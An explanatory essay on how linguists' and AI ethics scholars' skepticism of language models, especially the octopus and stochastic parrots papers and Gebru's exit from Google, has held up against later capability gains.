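# Ethics scholars' skepticism of language model capabilities, and how it aged

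## Language models in 2020 and the two communities that argued about them

A language model is a computer system trained to predict text. In 2020 and 2021, while companies competed to build the largest one, a group of linguists and AI ethics scholars argued that such systems do not understand language and that making them ever larger was a mistake. Their best-known statement is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), whose first authors were Emily M. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who co-led Google's Ethical AI team until December 2020. The models kept growing and became more capable as they grew. Many people who worry about the dangers of highly capable AI now say that the critics failed to foresee what scale would do. Judging that charge requires knowing which systems the critics were talking about, which were narrower than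 today's chatbots.

### Predicting the next word

Suppose a model receives the words "The tide went out and left the boat stuck in the". It assigns a probability to each possible next word, perhaps 0.40 for "sand", 0.15 for "mud", 0.05 for "harbor" and almost zero for "piano" (the figures are invented). During training the sentence comes from a real document, so the correct next word is known. Say it is "mud". The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct word, here −ln 0.15, or about 1.90. Training then adjusts the model slightly to make "mud" more likely in similar contexts. If its probability rose to 0.30, the error would fall to about 1.20. Over billions of words, the average error falls. To write text, a program draws a word using these probabilities, adds it to the end of the passage and runs the model again on the longer passage.

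The model receives only form, the observable side of language, such as written characters, and nobody tells it what mud is. If it predicts "mud" well, it has picked up some regularity that links boats, tides and mud in writing. The two communities disagreed about whether such regularities could ever amount to understanding.

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and its training data is the text it learns from. Both grew rapidly. Bender and colleagues listed BERT, Google's 2018 model, at 340 million parameters and 16 gigabytes of text. OpenAI's GPT-3, built two years later, had 175 billion parameters and 570 gigabytes, roughly 500 times the parameters and 36 times the text. Google's Switch-C reached 1.57 trillion parameters in early 2021. Engineers could find so much text only on the web, and they collected far more of it than anyone could read.

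Researchers measured progress with benchmarks, which are standardized tests whose scores often appear on a public leaderboard. In a typical benchmark, the system answers questions about short passages and is scored on how often it is right. Before testing BERT this way, researchers fine-tuned it, meaning they trained it a little further on examples of the task. GPT-3 could often attempt a new task from a few examples in its input, without further training.

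Today's chatbots are trained to predict text and then go through another stage, called post-training. In one form of post-training, people compare the system's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. In another, the system attempts problems, and training rewards successful attempts. GPT-3 in 2020 was a pure language model, trained only on text prediction, as were the other models the critics had in mind. Bender and colleagues defined a language model as a system trained on "string prediction tasks", where a string is a sequence of characters or words. A result from a system with post-training, images or software tools therefore does not automatically count against what they wrote.

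| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2018 | Google introduces BERT, which fills in words hidden in a passage |
| February 2019 | OpenAI announces GPT-2, which continues a text for several paragraphs |
| May 2020 | OpenAI publishes its paper on GPT-3 |
| July 2020 | Bender and Alexander Koller present the "octopus paper", on why form alone cannot teach meaning |
| March 2021 | Bender and colleagues present the stochastic parrots paper |
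| November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT |

In late 2026, developers still begin training the leading systems on text prediction, but they follow it with long post-training. Many of these systems also handle images and operate software tools. The leading systems do programming and mathematical work far beyond what GPT-3 could do, but philosophers and linguists still disagree about whether the systems understand any of it.

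### Two sets of worries

Research on AI ethics grew up around systems that made decisions about people. Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, traced the field to a workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning that first met in 2014. Its founders struggled to find an audience because most people thought that humans were biased and algorithms were not. That view soon became harder to hold. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate the risk of reoffending, wrongly flagged Black people more often than white people. The company behind the program disputed the analysis. In 2018 Gebru and Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at MIT, showed that commercial programs that guessed gender from photographs were nearly perfect on white men and highly inaccurate on Black women,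 probably because of the photographs that the companies had used to train them.

When these scholars turned to language models, they looked first at the training data. They expected models trained on ever more text scraped from the web to absorb its prejudices in a form that nobody could audit. They also worried about the models' electricity use, the concentration of research in a few rich companies, and large volumes of fluent text that readers would mistake for a person's considered words.

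By contrast, safety researchers, who study risks from highly capable AI, worried mainly that such a system could pursue aims its developers did not intend. They also worried that it could give malicious users abilities they would otherwise lack. On this view the danger grows with ability, so safety researchers had a professional reason to ask early how far scale would go. Some of them also helped scale the models. Dario Amodei, who had co-written an influential list of AI safety problems in 2016, also co-wrote the GPT-3 paper and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

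Gebru stated the difference in priorities as early as 2016, after a large AI conference where she had counted six Black people among 8,500 attendees. "I'm not worried about machines taking over the world," she wrote in a post that Simonite quoted. She was more worried about groupthink, insularity and arrogance among AI researchers. She was ranking her worries and made no prediction about what machines would be able to do, so the remark is not a failed forecast.

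The "ethics camp" was never a unified group. Koller, Bender's co-author on the octopus paper, is a computational linguist, and that paper is about the theory of meaning. Gary Marcus, perhaps the most persistent public skeptic of the models' abilities, is a cognitive scientist. Many ethics scholars never denied that the technology worked. Gebru's doctoral research used a neural network to identify 22 million cars in Google's street photographs and estimate from them who lived in a neighborhood, and an investor who heard one of her talks was impressed by how much Google could do with its data. People who fear police use of face recognition are usually afraid of what it can do as well as of its mistakes. The two communities also talked to each other. Bender and colleagues thanked Jack Clark and Miles Brundage, among others, for comments, and both had worked on policy at OpenAI.

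### A field that had already taken sides

Natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, was also divided, but along different lines. Quanta Magazine interviewed 19 current and former researchers for an oral history published in April 2025. They were looking back after ChatGPT's release, so their accounts surely include some hindsight, but they agree on how bad the atmosphere was in the years before it.

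The argument began with BERT, which broke records on one benchmark after another. Sam Bowman, then at New York University and now at Anthropic, checked the entries for a leaderboard and noticed that more and more of the winners were old or simple ideas at a larger scale. He remembers most of his colleagues assuming that the approach would not get much further without new breakthroughs, but he began to wonder what would happen if the trend continued. Julian Michael, then a doctoral student, saw the same trend and found it dull. Meanwhile, Bender was having what she described to Quanta Magazine as "unending arguments on Twitter" with people who insisted that the models understood language. Koller suggested making the case in a peer-reviewed paper to put an end to the matter. "It did not put an end to it," Bender said. Michael wrote a paper-length rebuttal and had Bender correct a draft.

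GPT-3 arrived during this debate. Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, gave it logic questions, confident that he could expose it as a party trick. After repeated attempts, he had to tell his group that it was much more than that. Chris Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania tried it on the subjects of his students' dissertations and thought he could reproduce five years of a student's work in a month. Yejin Choi, who studies common sense in machines, was more measured. She had found GPT-2 close to useless in her tests, and she judged GPT-3 "about two-thirds good". These recollections of informal trials do not establish what GPT-3 could do, but they show that some well-placed skeptics changed their minds in 2020, before the stochastic parrots paper appeared.

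Other researchers objected to the terms on which they had to study GPT-3, since OpenAI sold access to it and kept its code private. Anna Rogers, a computational linguist, gave up on designing another benchmark because she felt she would be testing a company's product for free. The parrots paper then added an ethical argument to a field that was already split over method. Kalika Bali of Microsoft Research India thought the paper raised points the field had neglected, including its indifference to all but a handful of languages, but she disliked how everyone lined up for or against it. Students felt they had to choose a side. In the summer of 2022, researchers surveyed the field on 30 controversial propositions, including that scaling solves practically any important problem. Liam Dugan, then a new doctoral student, saw three groups in the responses: linguists who distrusted the raw technology,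 a middle group, and a "completely crazy side" that expected scaling to lead to general intelligence. He dismissed the last group at the time, a few months before ChatGPT came out.

### The dispute at Google

The public learned of the parrots paper through a personnel dispute. Gebru and Bender had begun the paper in September 2020 with Margaret Mitchell, the other leader of Google's Ethical AI team, and four more authors. In November, Simonite reported, the Google executive Megan Kacholia ordered Gebru to retract the paper or remove the Google authors' names. Gebru offered to remove her own name if Google disclosed who had reviewed the work and how, and set up a more open process for the future; otherwise she would leave once her team was settled. She also sent colleagues an angry email about the company's treatment of women and minorities. Google rejected the offer, cited that email, and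 ended her employment immediately. Gebru says she was fired, while Google says she resigned. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* includes both sides' emails. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, wrote that the authors had given reviewers one day instead of the required two weeks and had ignored newer work on energy efficiency and reducing bias. Gebru wrote that she had sent the paper to more than 30 researchers and had alerted the public relations and policy staff before writing it, and that her superiors would let her hear the objections only from a confidential document. Another Google researcher, Nicolas Le Roux, said that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review, according to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google*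 (2020). After Gebru's exit, Mitchell used a script to retrieve notes on alleged discrimination from her work email. Google suspended her in January 2021 and fired her on February 19, citing breaches of its conduct and security rules, including the removal of confidential documents. Mitchell saw this as a reprisal and wrote that Gebru's firing had traumatized the team and that "we are being increasingly punished for that trauma", as quoted in Bloomberg News' *Google fires researcher Meg Mitchell, escalating AI saga* (2021). Google finished its inquiry into Gebru's exit the same day but did not disclose the findings, according to Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021). Simonite could not establish who had decided to stop the paper, or why. The conference accepted the paper, which was published under four names, including "Shmargaret Shmitchell".

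Dean's two objections to the paper's content were about energy and bias. In his email, he did not dispute the statement that language models do not understand language. MIT Technology Review reported that month that most AI researchers accepted that statement, which is hard to reconcile with the fights that Bender, Michael and Bowman remember.

### Meaning, capability and harm

A reader who asks whether the critics were right has to ask it about three kinds of statement.

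Bender and colleagues wrote that language models have no access to meaning because their training data contain only form. This claim concerns what the models lack, however well they perform. Bender and colleagues knew that test scores were high and were not predicting low ones. Whether they were right depends on what meaning is and on what happens inside the model.

A capability claim says what a system can or cannot do, specifically enough that a test could show it to be false. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) makes a clear one in a footnote, which says that automatic captioning "likely may never be good enough to replace human-generated captions". Other claims in the paper are harder to test. For example, it says that language models succeed only at tasks "that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form". That sounds like a limit on ability, but unless somebody lists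 those tasks in advance, any task a model newly succeeds at can be counted as one of them, and no evidence could refute the claim.

Warnings about harm concern what happens to people when companies build and sell these systems. They can be right even if the claims about ability are wrong, and some of the harms get worse as the models get better. One of the paper's examples was that extremists could use GPT-3 to fill a recruitment forum with imaginary sympathizers, which would hardly work with a model that wrote badly. Checking such a warning means finding out whether the harm occurred, how often, and whether larger models contributed to it. DAIR, the institute that Gebru founded after leaving Google, declared on its page for *Stochastic Parrots Day*, an event in March 2023, that many of the predicted harms had come to pass, but an announcement from the paper's own side is a poor substitute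 for that checking. The page offered two examples. One, an engineer who thought a chatbot was sentient, fits the paper's warning that people would read a mind into fluent text. The other, exploited workers who filter hateful content, is a real grievance, but it is not among the risks listed in the paper's conclusion.

Some sentences combine a theoretical claim with an empirical one. Bender and colleagues wrote that a language model's text is not grounded in communicative intent or in any model of the world. The claim about intent depends on a theory of communication, but researchers can test the claim about a model of the world by looking for one inside a trained system.

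## The octopus argument that meaning cannot be learned from text alone

The octopus paper began as a complaint about vocabulary. Google's researchers had described training a model that "understands sentence relationships", other researchers credited BERT with "machine comprehension", and business websites repeated the claims. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) wrote that these were "gross overclaims" if the words meant what they mean when applied to people. They added that researchers who intended the words as technical terms should have defined them.

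Bender and Koller accepted that the models had learned a good deal about language. Researchers who examined BERT had found that it encoded information about subject-verb agreement and about which words in a sentence depend on which. But some of its best scores were misleading. BERT did very well on a test of understanding arguments until Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao added questions altered by negating one part, so that no single word favored either answer. Its score then fell to chance. Such a finding applies to one model on one test, and a later model might do better, so Bender and Koller wanted a theoretical argument that would cover any model trained only on form, whatever its size. The Association for Computational Linguistics gave their paper the prize for best paper on the theme of its 2020 conference, which was taking stock of the field.

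### Meaning as a set of pairs

Bender and Koller counted as form not only written text but also the movements of a speaker's mouth or a signer's hands. Meaning connects form to something outside language. They wrote it as a relation, which in mathematics is a set of pairs:

M ⊆ E × I

Here E contains the expressions of a language and I contains communicative intents, the purposes for which people speak. A pair (e, i) belongs to M if a speaker can use the expression e to evoke the intent i. Someone who says "It's cold in here" to a friend beside an open window may want the friend to close it, so M pairs the sentence with that request. Understanding means recovering i from e, as the friend does on realizing that the speaker wants the window closed.

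A tourist admiring a wine cellar could say the same sentence and want nothing closed. Linguists call the part that stays constant across such uses the conventional or standing meaning, which here is roughly that the temperature around the speaker is low. Each language supplies a relation of its own for this:

C ⊆ E × S

The relation C consists of pairs (e, s), each joining an expression e to its standing meaning s. Bender and Koller did not choose among the competing theories of what s is. They required only that s have an interpretation, such as some way of testing the sentence for truth against a model of the world. C therefore also connects language to something outside it, so a diagram of a sentence's grammar, however abstract, cannot be its meaning.

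In conversation, a speaker picks an expression whose standing meaning suits their intent. The listener reconstructs that meaning, then works out the intent from what they know about the situation and guess about the speaker's state of mind. In an example borrowed from the psychologist Herbert Clark, a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon" for the camera, and the listener has to figure out that this means putting a hand inside the coat. An intent can also concern something that isn't physical, such as a bank account, a computer's file system or a world the speaker has made up, and it doesn't have to match the facts, since people can lie.

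M is like a table with expressions in the left column and intents in the right. A pure language model receives only the left column. Those expressions reflect what people meant, because speakers chose them to express their intents. But Bender and Koller argue that, in principle, they carry too little information for a learner to reconstruct the right column or the standing meanings in C. Researchers have since looked for mathematical proofs of related limits in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021) and *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026).

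### What they took from Searle and Harnad

The octopus argument builds on older ones, including one the philosopher John Searle made in 1980. He imagined a person in a room who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following rules in a library of books. To people outside the room, the person seems to understand Chinese, but Searle held that nothing in the room does. Bender and Koller took this as a warning against judging understanding by fluent output, especially since people had already grown attached to ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot, even though they knew it was a program.

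The octopus argument combines Searle's Chinese room with the symbol grounding problem, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's question of how symbols come to be about anything. Harnad pointed out in 1990 that nobody could learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone, because every definition leads only to more Chinese characters. Searle's person follows rules that somebody else has written, whereas the octopus has to discover patterns for itself. The story is therefore aimed, as *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) puts it, at statistical models trained only on text.

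### The cable, the catapult and the bear

Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages by telegraph through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns, and over time it learns to predict B's replies with great accuracy. It also notices that some words appear in similar contexts and may treat them as roughly interchangeable. Even then, Bender and Koller say, it could not pick out the object a word refers to from several placed in front of it.

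One day the octopus gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A as if it were B. This is a weak form of the Turing test, in which a judge has to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone. It is weak because A has no reason to be suspicious.

Most of what A and B have sent each other is evening chat about their days, and the octopus can probably reply to this convincingly. In slides from the conference talk on the argument, included in the University of Washington's course slides *Neural language models*, A admires a sunset and is told it is like a lava lamp. Such exchanges are mainly social, so a reply only has to fit with the other messages.

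Then A invents a coconut catapult. She sends B detailed instructions for building it and asks how it went and what he would improve. The octopus does not know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, so it could not build the catapult even if it had a way to do so underwater. It can only draw on B's replies to similarly worded messages. Perhaps it has grouped "coconut" with "mango" and "rope" with "nail", and B often said "Cool idea, great job!" when A wrote about those, so it sends that. A may well be satisfied, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. She assumes that whoever writes English sentences intends something by them, and she thinks she knows who is writing. Bender and Koller stress that A can make sense of the octopus's words even if they did not make sense when the octopus sent them. In a public debate in March 2025, Bender still argued that a chatbot makes sense only because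 its users are making sense of it, according to the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025).

Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and begs B to tell her how to make a weapon. The octopus, answering as B, can't just offer praise this time. A useful answer has to connect the words to the real sticks and bear, and the octopus doesn't know what A means. Bender and Koller write that it would fail the Turing test here if A survived long enough to notice the deception. They also typed a version of the plea into GPT-2, which gave no usable advice.

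The bear example is memorable, but it tests more than whether the octopus has learned meaning. Bender and Koller acknowledge that the task also takes reasoning and creative thinking. Many people who know what "bear" and "stick" mean would have no good advice to give, so a useless answer does not by itself show that meaning is missing.

### Java code and unlabeled photographs

Bender and Koller added two narrower cases to separate meaning from ingenuity. One uses the programming language Java, in which meaning is much easier to define than in English. A program's meaning can be treated as a function that maps inputs to outputs, so the meaning relation for Java is a set of pairs of programs and functions. They imagined training a language model of any kind, for any length of time, on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. The model gets only the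 code, without a compiler, sample inputs or outputs. It is then given a program and asked for the result of running it.

In the other case, a learner trains on a large body of English text and also has a large collection of photographs, but nothing links the text to the photographs. At test time, it receives a picture and the question "How many dogs in the picture are jumping?" Or it reads that Kim saw the picture and exclaimed over a cute dog, and it has to mark the part of the photograph that is cute.

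The authors acknowledge that both tests are ridiculous. Their University of Washington slides include a page headed "That's not fair!" with the reply "Of course not!" They want the reader to notice why the tests are unfair. Someone who has learned Java knows how to execute Java code, and someone who has learned English can answer questions about things in a picture, but the data left out what a learner would need to do either.

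The photograph case is the more revealing of the two because the learner has both pictures of dogs and the word "dog", and lacks only the connection between them. How much this proves depends on what can create such a connection. According to *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), the octopus argument is strongest if a representation can be about something only through causal or informational links to the world. Other philosophers allow that a match in structure between words and things might be enough, and researchers have since tried to align models of text with models of images.

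### How children learn words

Bender and Koller argued that children do not learn a language just by hearing it. They were replying to a common argument that language models might learn meaning because children seem to pick up a language this way. Catherine Snow and colleagues noted in passing in 1976 that Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. In experiments that Patricia Kuhl described in 2007, infants in English-speaking homes learned to tell Mandarin speech sounds apart after brief play with a Mandarin speaker, but not from Mandarin television or radio.

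The key factor seems to be joint attention, when a child and an adult attend to the same thing and both know it. Dare Baldwin found that toddlers of 18 to 20 months learned a new word from someone who shared their attention, but not from a voice behind a screen. Toddlers also had larger vocabularies if their caregivers tended to name whatever the child was already looking at. Adults can still learn a great deal from books. According to the University of Washington slides, once people have learned a language through interaction, they can use it without sharing a situation with the writer. For example, readers who have never seen a catapult can understand a description of one because they already know what rope and wood are.

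This is good evidence about children, but the inference from children to machines is weak. Bender and Koller conclude that since children do not learn meaning from form alone, we should not expect machines to. But Kuhl's infants were learning to distinguish sounds, which are form, and they failed at even that without a live partner. Language models master the forms of a language without a partner, so they evidently do not learn as infants do. Television also shows pictures along with the speech. If children learn little from it, they must need interaction, which is a stronger requirement than the connection to the world that the photograph case lacks.

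### What the argument leaves open

The claim that meaning cannot be learned in principle covers any system trained only on string prediction. Bender and Koller excluded systems trained further on reading comprehension tests, because such tests specify how pieces of text relate in meaning, and a good enough model might learn some aspects of meaning from them. Other data could also help, such as photographs paired with text, recordings of where a listener looks, or dialogues marked for whether the speakers understood each other. Bender and Koller called this an exciting avenue of research. In their view, a learner can acquire meaning to the extent that its data represent communicative intent.

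Post-training also gives models a signal beyond string prediction, so developers of today's chatbots could even cite the octopus paper in defense of their method. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* goes further and credits the argument with foresight, because the most capable models no longer learn from text alone.

Bender and Koller wrote that large language models might well become important components of a full solution to language understanding. They thought BERT had probably learned something about meaning, in the sense that grammar reflects meaning incompletely but usefully. But they worried that the field might be heading in the wrong direction. Earlier generations of researchers had also made steady progress on the tasks of their time, first with grammars and then with statistics, before serious shortcomings appeared that their methods could not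 fix. The paper's title refers to a field climbing fast without checking whether it is on the right hill. To check, they recommended testing a model across many tasks, building tasks more carefully, and examining successes as suspiciously as errors.

### "But there is so much form out there"

Bender and Koller had argued about the paper with colleagues for 18 months, and they devoted a section to the objections they kept hearing. One was that enough text would make up for what each text lacks. They answered that no amount of text would help if none of it came paired with its meaning. The octopus can already listen for as long as it wants, and the Java model already has all the code on GitHub.

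They also thought that the octopus could not keep producing plausible replies without learning meaning, however much text it saw, because people constantly form new intents about their changing lives, and the octopus "would need to memorize infinitely many stimulus-response pairs". They accepted that it might score well where nobody expects perfection, but they did not think this would lead to humanlike understanding.

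This is the weakest of their replies. A system without understanding can do more than memorize, because a finite set of rules can cover endlessly many new cases, as the grammar of any language does. The octopus already generalizes when it answers a message about coconuts as B would have answered one about mangoes. How far a learner can generalize surely depends on how much text it has and how varied that text is. Two castaways' chat contains very little about weapons, whereas the web contains plans for catapults and advice about bears. The amount of text can therefore determine how long the octopus fools A, even if it has no bearing on whether the octopus grasps meaning as they define it.

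Another objection concerned the Java case. Code on GitHub includes unit tests, short programs that check other code by stating an input and the output it should produce, so the training data does contain some of the missing input-output pairs. Bender and Koller conceded this, but said that developers would have to build in the learner's ability to recognize and interpret unit tests. Such a learner has partial grounding in addition to form.

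The reply assumes that a model could not work out on its own what a unit test is. To a pure language model, a unit test is just more text to predict, but correctly predicting the stated output of an unfamiliar function requires something close to running the function. Ordinary writing contains similar cues. People online put "tl;dr", short for "too long; didn't read", before a summary, and OpenAI's researchers had used the phrase to get summaries out of GPT-2. Bender and Koller left open whether to say that the model finds summaries without understanding the text, or that the "tl;dr" label gives it a signal beyond pure form. If the second description is right, a large collection of web text is not pure form, and it is hard to say which real systems are covered by the claim that meaning cannot, in principle, be learned from form alone.

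### From a claim of principle to an expectation about behavior

Bender and Koller also made a claim about performance, which does not follow from the claim that meaning cannot be learned from text alone. They wrote that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test" because it cannot connect its utterances to the world, and that the octopus's use of language "will eventually diverge" from that of someone who can ground words in intents.

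Bender and Koller differ from Searle in expecting the deception to be discovered, since the people outside Searle's room never discover it. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), a paper on how the internal states of language models could be about anything at all, retells the octopus story more like Searle's, so that the people might never notice the switch. It notes that Bender and Koller expected the octopus to be caught. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, likewise reads Bender and Koller as claiming that more complicated questions would necessarily expose it.

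The expectation follows from the principle only if nobody can keep responding well to new situations without the meaning relation. Bender and Koller argued that people talk about their physical, social and mental world, so the reasoning behind a good answer must draw on information about that world. But a learner might get such information from text and still lack meaning in their sense. Sam Bowman made this point in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021). He found the principle straightforward and convincing under some mainstream definitions of meaning, though not all. Under such a definition, he noted, a translation system could build a rich internal model of the world from language alone and consult it for every sentence, yet still have no access to meaning. Nothing about such a system suggests that it would fail in a new situation such as the bear attack.

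The expectation is also vague, because "sufficiently sensitive" sets no standard. If a model passes a test, one can always reply that the test was too easy. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) considered using the octopus story as a test of understanding and found that it had severe drawbacks, much like those of the Turing test. Bender and Koller faced the same difficulty with machine translation. Researchers had begun building translation systems from separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated examples. Bender and Koller admitted that if such systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They suggested concluding instead that accurate translation does not require understanding. That is consistent with their definitions, but it makes the expectation as hard to refute as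 the parrots paper's claim about tasks that need only linguistic form. They made a firmer claim in an appendix, where they argued that completing "Three plus five equals" was beyond GPT-2 and "any pure LM".

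## What the stochastic parrots paper said about ever-larger models

In the octopus paper, Bender and Koller had asked what a learner could get out of text. Eight months later, Bender and new co-authors asked a more practical question in the subtitle of the parrots paper, "Can Language Models Be Too Big?" They ran no experiments. Apart from checking how many recent papers in a sample cited BERT (about 26%), they relied on measurements that other people had published, and used these to argue for what researchers should do.

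The paper covers many topics, partly because seven people worked on it. In slides for a 2022 talk, Bender credited Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson alongside the four published authors. Hutchinson had measured how BERT treats phrases about disability, and Díaz had co-written a study of older people's blogs. The paper cites both studies in its argument about training data.

### Energy and money

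Bender and colleagues wanted researchers to consider a model's environmental impact before anything else. Their main figures came from Emma Strubell and colleagues, who had estimated that developing one translation model emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person accounts for about five tonnes a year. That estimate is far too high for an ordinary training run, because it included an automated search for the best design, which takes much more computing than training a chosen design once. Training the smaller version of BERT took roughly as much energy as one flight across America. The stochastic parrots paper gives no figure for GPT-3.

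Strubell and colleagues had also estimated that the same kind of search cost about $150,000 in computing for an extra 0.1 points on BLEU, a score for how closely a machine translation matches human ones. Bender and colleagues worried that such prices would shut out most researchers and most languages. They asked whether people in the Maldives, which rising seas threaten, should bear the environmental harm of ever larger English models when nobody was building similar ones for Dhivehi, the language spoken there. This argument is about who bears the harm, and its strength depends on how large the harm is. Bender and colleagues also noted that running a popular model might eventually use more energy than training it, but they had no numbers for that either.

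### Training data that nobody can read

Bender and colleagues argued that making a dataset larger doesn't ensure that it represents more kinds of people, because people with little power are lost at every stage of collecting it. GPT-2's training data came from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and in a 2016 survey 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Surveys of Wikipedia's editors found that between 8.8% and 15% were women or girls. On Twitter, some people who received death threats lost their accounts while the senders kept theirs.

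Filtering could make this worse. For GPT-3, OpenAI kept the web pages that most resembled Wikipedia, a collection of books and GPT-2's training data. The makers of the dataset behind Switch-C removed every page containing one of about 400 "bad" words, most of them about sex. The list included "twink", a slang word for a young gay man, so "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" warned that the filter would remove pages by and for gay people along with the pornography.

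These facts show that web text overrepresents some groups. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" went further, concluding that white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist views are more common in the data than in the population. The paper offered no measurement of this, and a survey of who uses Reddit cannot provide one. Its evidence about the models themselves was better. BERT associated phrases about disabled people with more negative words, and GPT-3 could produce toxic sentences from harmless prompts. Researchers had also traced 272,000 documents in GPT-2's training data to unreliable news sites and 63,000 to forums that Reddit had banned.

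The authors also doubted that testing a finished model would solve the problem. A widely used toxicity scorer rated sentences as more toxic just because they mentioned a marginalized group, and testers have to know in advance which groups to check. The authors also feared what they called "value-lock", in which a model keeps repeating the language of the period its data came from while movements such as Black Lives Matter change how people talk. They doubted that even large companies could afford to retrain their models often enough to keep up.

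"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" used the term "documentation debt" for the general problem of datasets that are undocumented and have grown too large to document. It recommended budgeting for documentation at the start and collecting only as much data as the budget covers. This rule is the closest the paper comes to answering the question in its title, since it treats a dataset as too big when the people who made it can no longer describe what is in it.

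### Beating the tests

Researchers were spending much of their time measuring how well BERT and its successors did on tests of language understanding, and building new tests once the models beat the old ones. Bender and colleagues also thought this used up time that could have gone into methods that capture meaning, or into carefully chosen datasets for more of the world's languages.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" based this on a flat statement that "no actual language understanding is taking place" when language models do such tasks. Its support was the octopus argument and experiments like Niven and Kao's, in which models failed after researchers removed misleading cues from a test. Only the octopus argument could cover every language model, but the paper did not separate it from the experiments, and treated a few results on models like BERT as if they had settled the matter for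 all language models.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" asks whether researchers have learned anything about building machines that understand, or have been misled, if a large model can "cheat its way through tests meant to require language understanding". The word "cheat" strongly suggests that the paper's answer is that they have been misled, but the same sentence grants that a model with hundreds of billions of parameters might well pass the tests.

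### What makes a model a stochastic parrot

Older language models processed about five words at a time, while newer ones could produce paragraphs that stayed on topic. As an example, Bender and colleagues reproduced an answer in which GPT-3 gave a long biography of the leader of a Russian mercenary group, with dates and postings. They were interested in why the biography reads like something a person meant, and did not discuss whether it was accurate.

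Their explanation extends the octopus story, in which A supplies the meaning of the replies herself. Even when people read a stranger's text, they automatically form a rough picture of who wrote it and use that picture to interpret the words. So they do the same with a language model's output, although nobody meant anything by it. The authors concluded that a language model is a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilities of how they combine but "without any reference to meaning". They called such a system a stochastic parrot, "stochastic" meaning that chance plays a part.

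Part of that definition follows from the octopus argument, and part describes how the models work. The description is the weaker part, because a model that has learned good probabilities doesn't combine words haphazardly. "Stitching together" also suggests reused scraps, but a language model can assign probabilities to sentences nobody has written before.

The theory of meaning can also be disputed. According to *Mapping Latent Spaces*, which discusses language models as models of culture, historians often use "meaning" for something more collective than what one person intends to convey to another. Debates about what a literary work means may depend on books that appeared a century earlier or later. A model of many people's writing might capture some of this collective meaning without having any intentions.

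### Which harms depend on the lack of understanding

Bender and colleagues introduced most of the harms they listed as results of "ersatz fluency and coherence", but most of the list would still hold if language models turned out to understand something.

| Harm | Evidence in the paper | If the model did understand language |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions and expense | Estimates for a few models | No change |
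| Biased or abusive text | Tests of BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3 | Remains, since people who understand language also write such text |
| Bias in classifiers and search engines | Studies of earlier systems | Remains, even if the system generates no text |
| Leaks of personal data | An attack that extracted such data from a model | No change |
| Propaganda and ghostwritten term papers | A trial of GPT-3 posing as a conspiracy theorist | Remains, and probably gets worse |
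| Fluent mistranslation | The arrest of a Palestinian man | Shrinks if understanding brings accuracy |
| Text that nobody answers for | A theory of how people communicate | Remains unless someone takes responsibility |
| Misdirected research | Tests with the misleading cues removed | Mostly disappears |

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" acknowledged that the leaks do not depend on how coherent a model's output seems. The translation case is the most vivid on the list, but it has little to do with large language models. In 2017, the year before Google introduced BERT, Israeli police arrested a man after software mistranslated his Facebook post, "good morning," as "attack them" in Hebrew. The paper used the case to argue that larger models would make such errors harder to spot, because longer fluent passages could hide the clues to a mistake.

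"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" tied the risk that people will take a model's output for someone's considered words to accountability as well as to meaning. A footnote discussed systems that steer a language model towards a certain style or topic, and denied that this amounts to communicative intent. It suggested that one way to tell the difference is to ask whether the system, or the organization that runs it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. A company could accept or refuse that responsibility regardless of how much its model understands.

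In *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, the critic SE Gyges says the paper should have been at least two papers, one raising valid ethical concerns and another making the parrot claim, which Gyges considers either irrelevant or wrong in every detail. The table largely supports this division. But the ethical half relies partly on the parrot claim, because the paper uses it to explain why readers would trust text they had no reason to trust.

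### Should anyone build larger ones?

Bender and colleagues' recommendations were mostly about planning. They wanted researchers to report energy use, choose data to suit the task, and write down why they chose it and whom the system might hurt. They recommended "pre-mortems", in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works out why, and "value sensitive design", a set of methods for consulting the people a technology affects, including those who never use it. They also asked whether developers could watermark generated text to make it detectable, and whether regulation could help. Their strongest warning was about systems built to mimic people believably, which they said risked "extreme harms".

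"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also considered what might be lost by not building ever-larger models. Larger language models had helped to improve speech recognition, which deaf people can use for captions. But the paper argued that the largest models were usually too slow for live captioning and that there might be other ways to improve it. If large models proved critical, the paper recommended that developers keep them for speech recognition while limiting the harm they could do as text generators.

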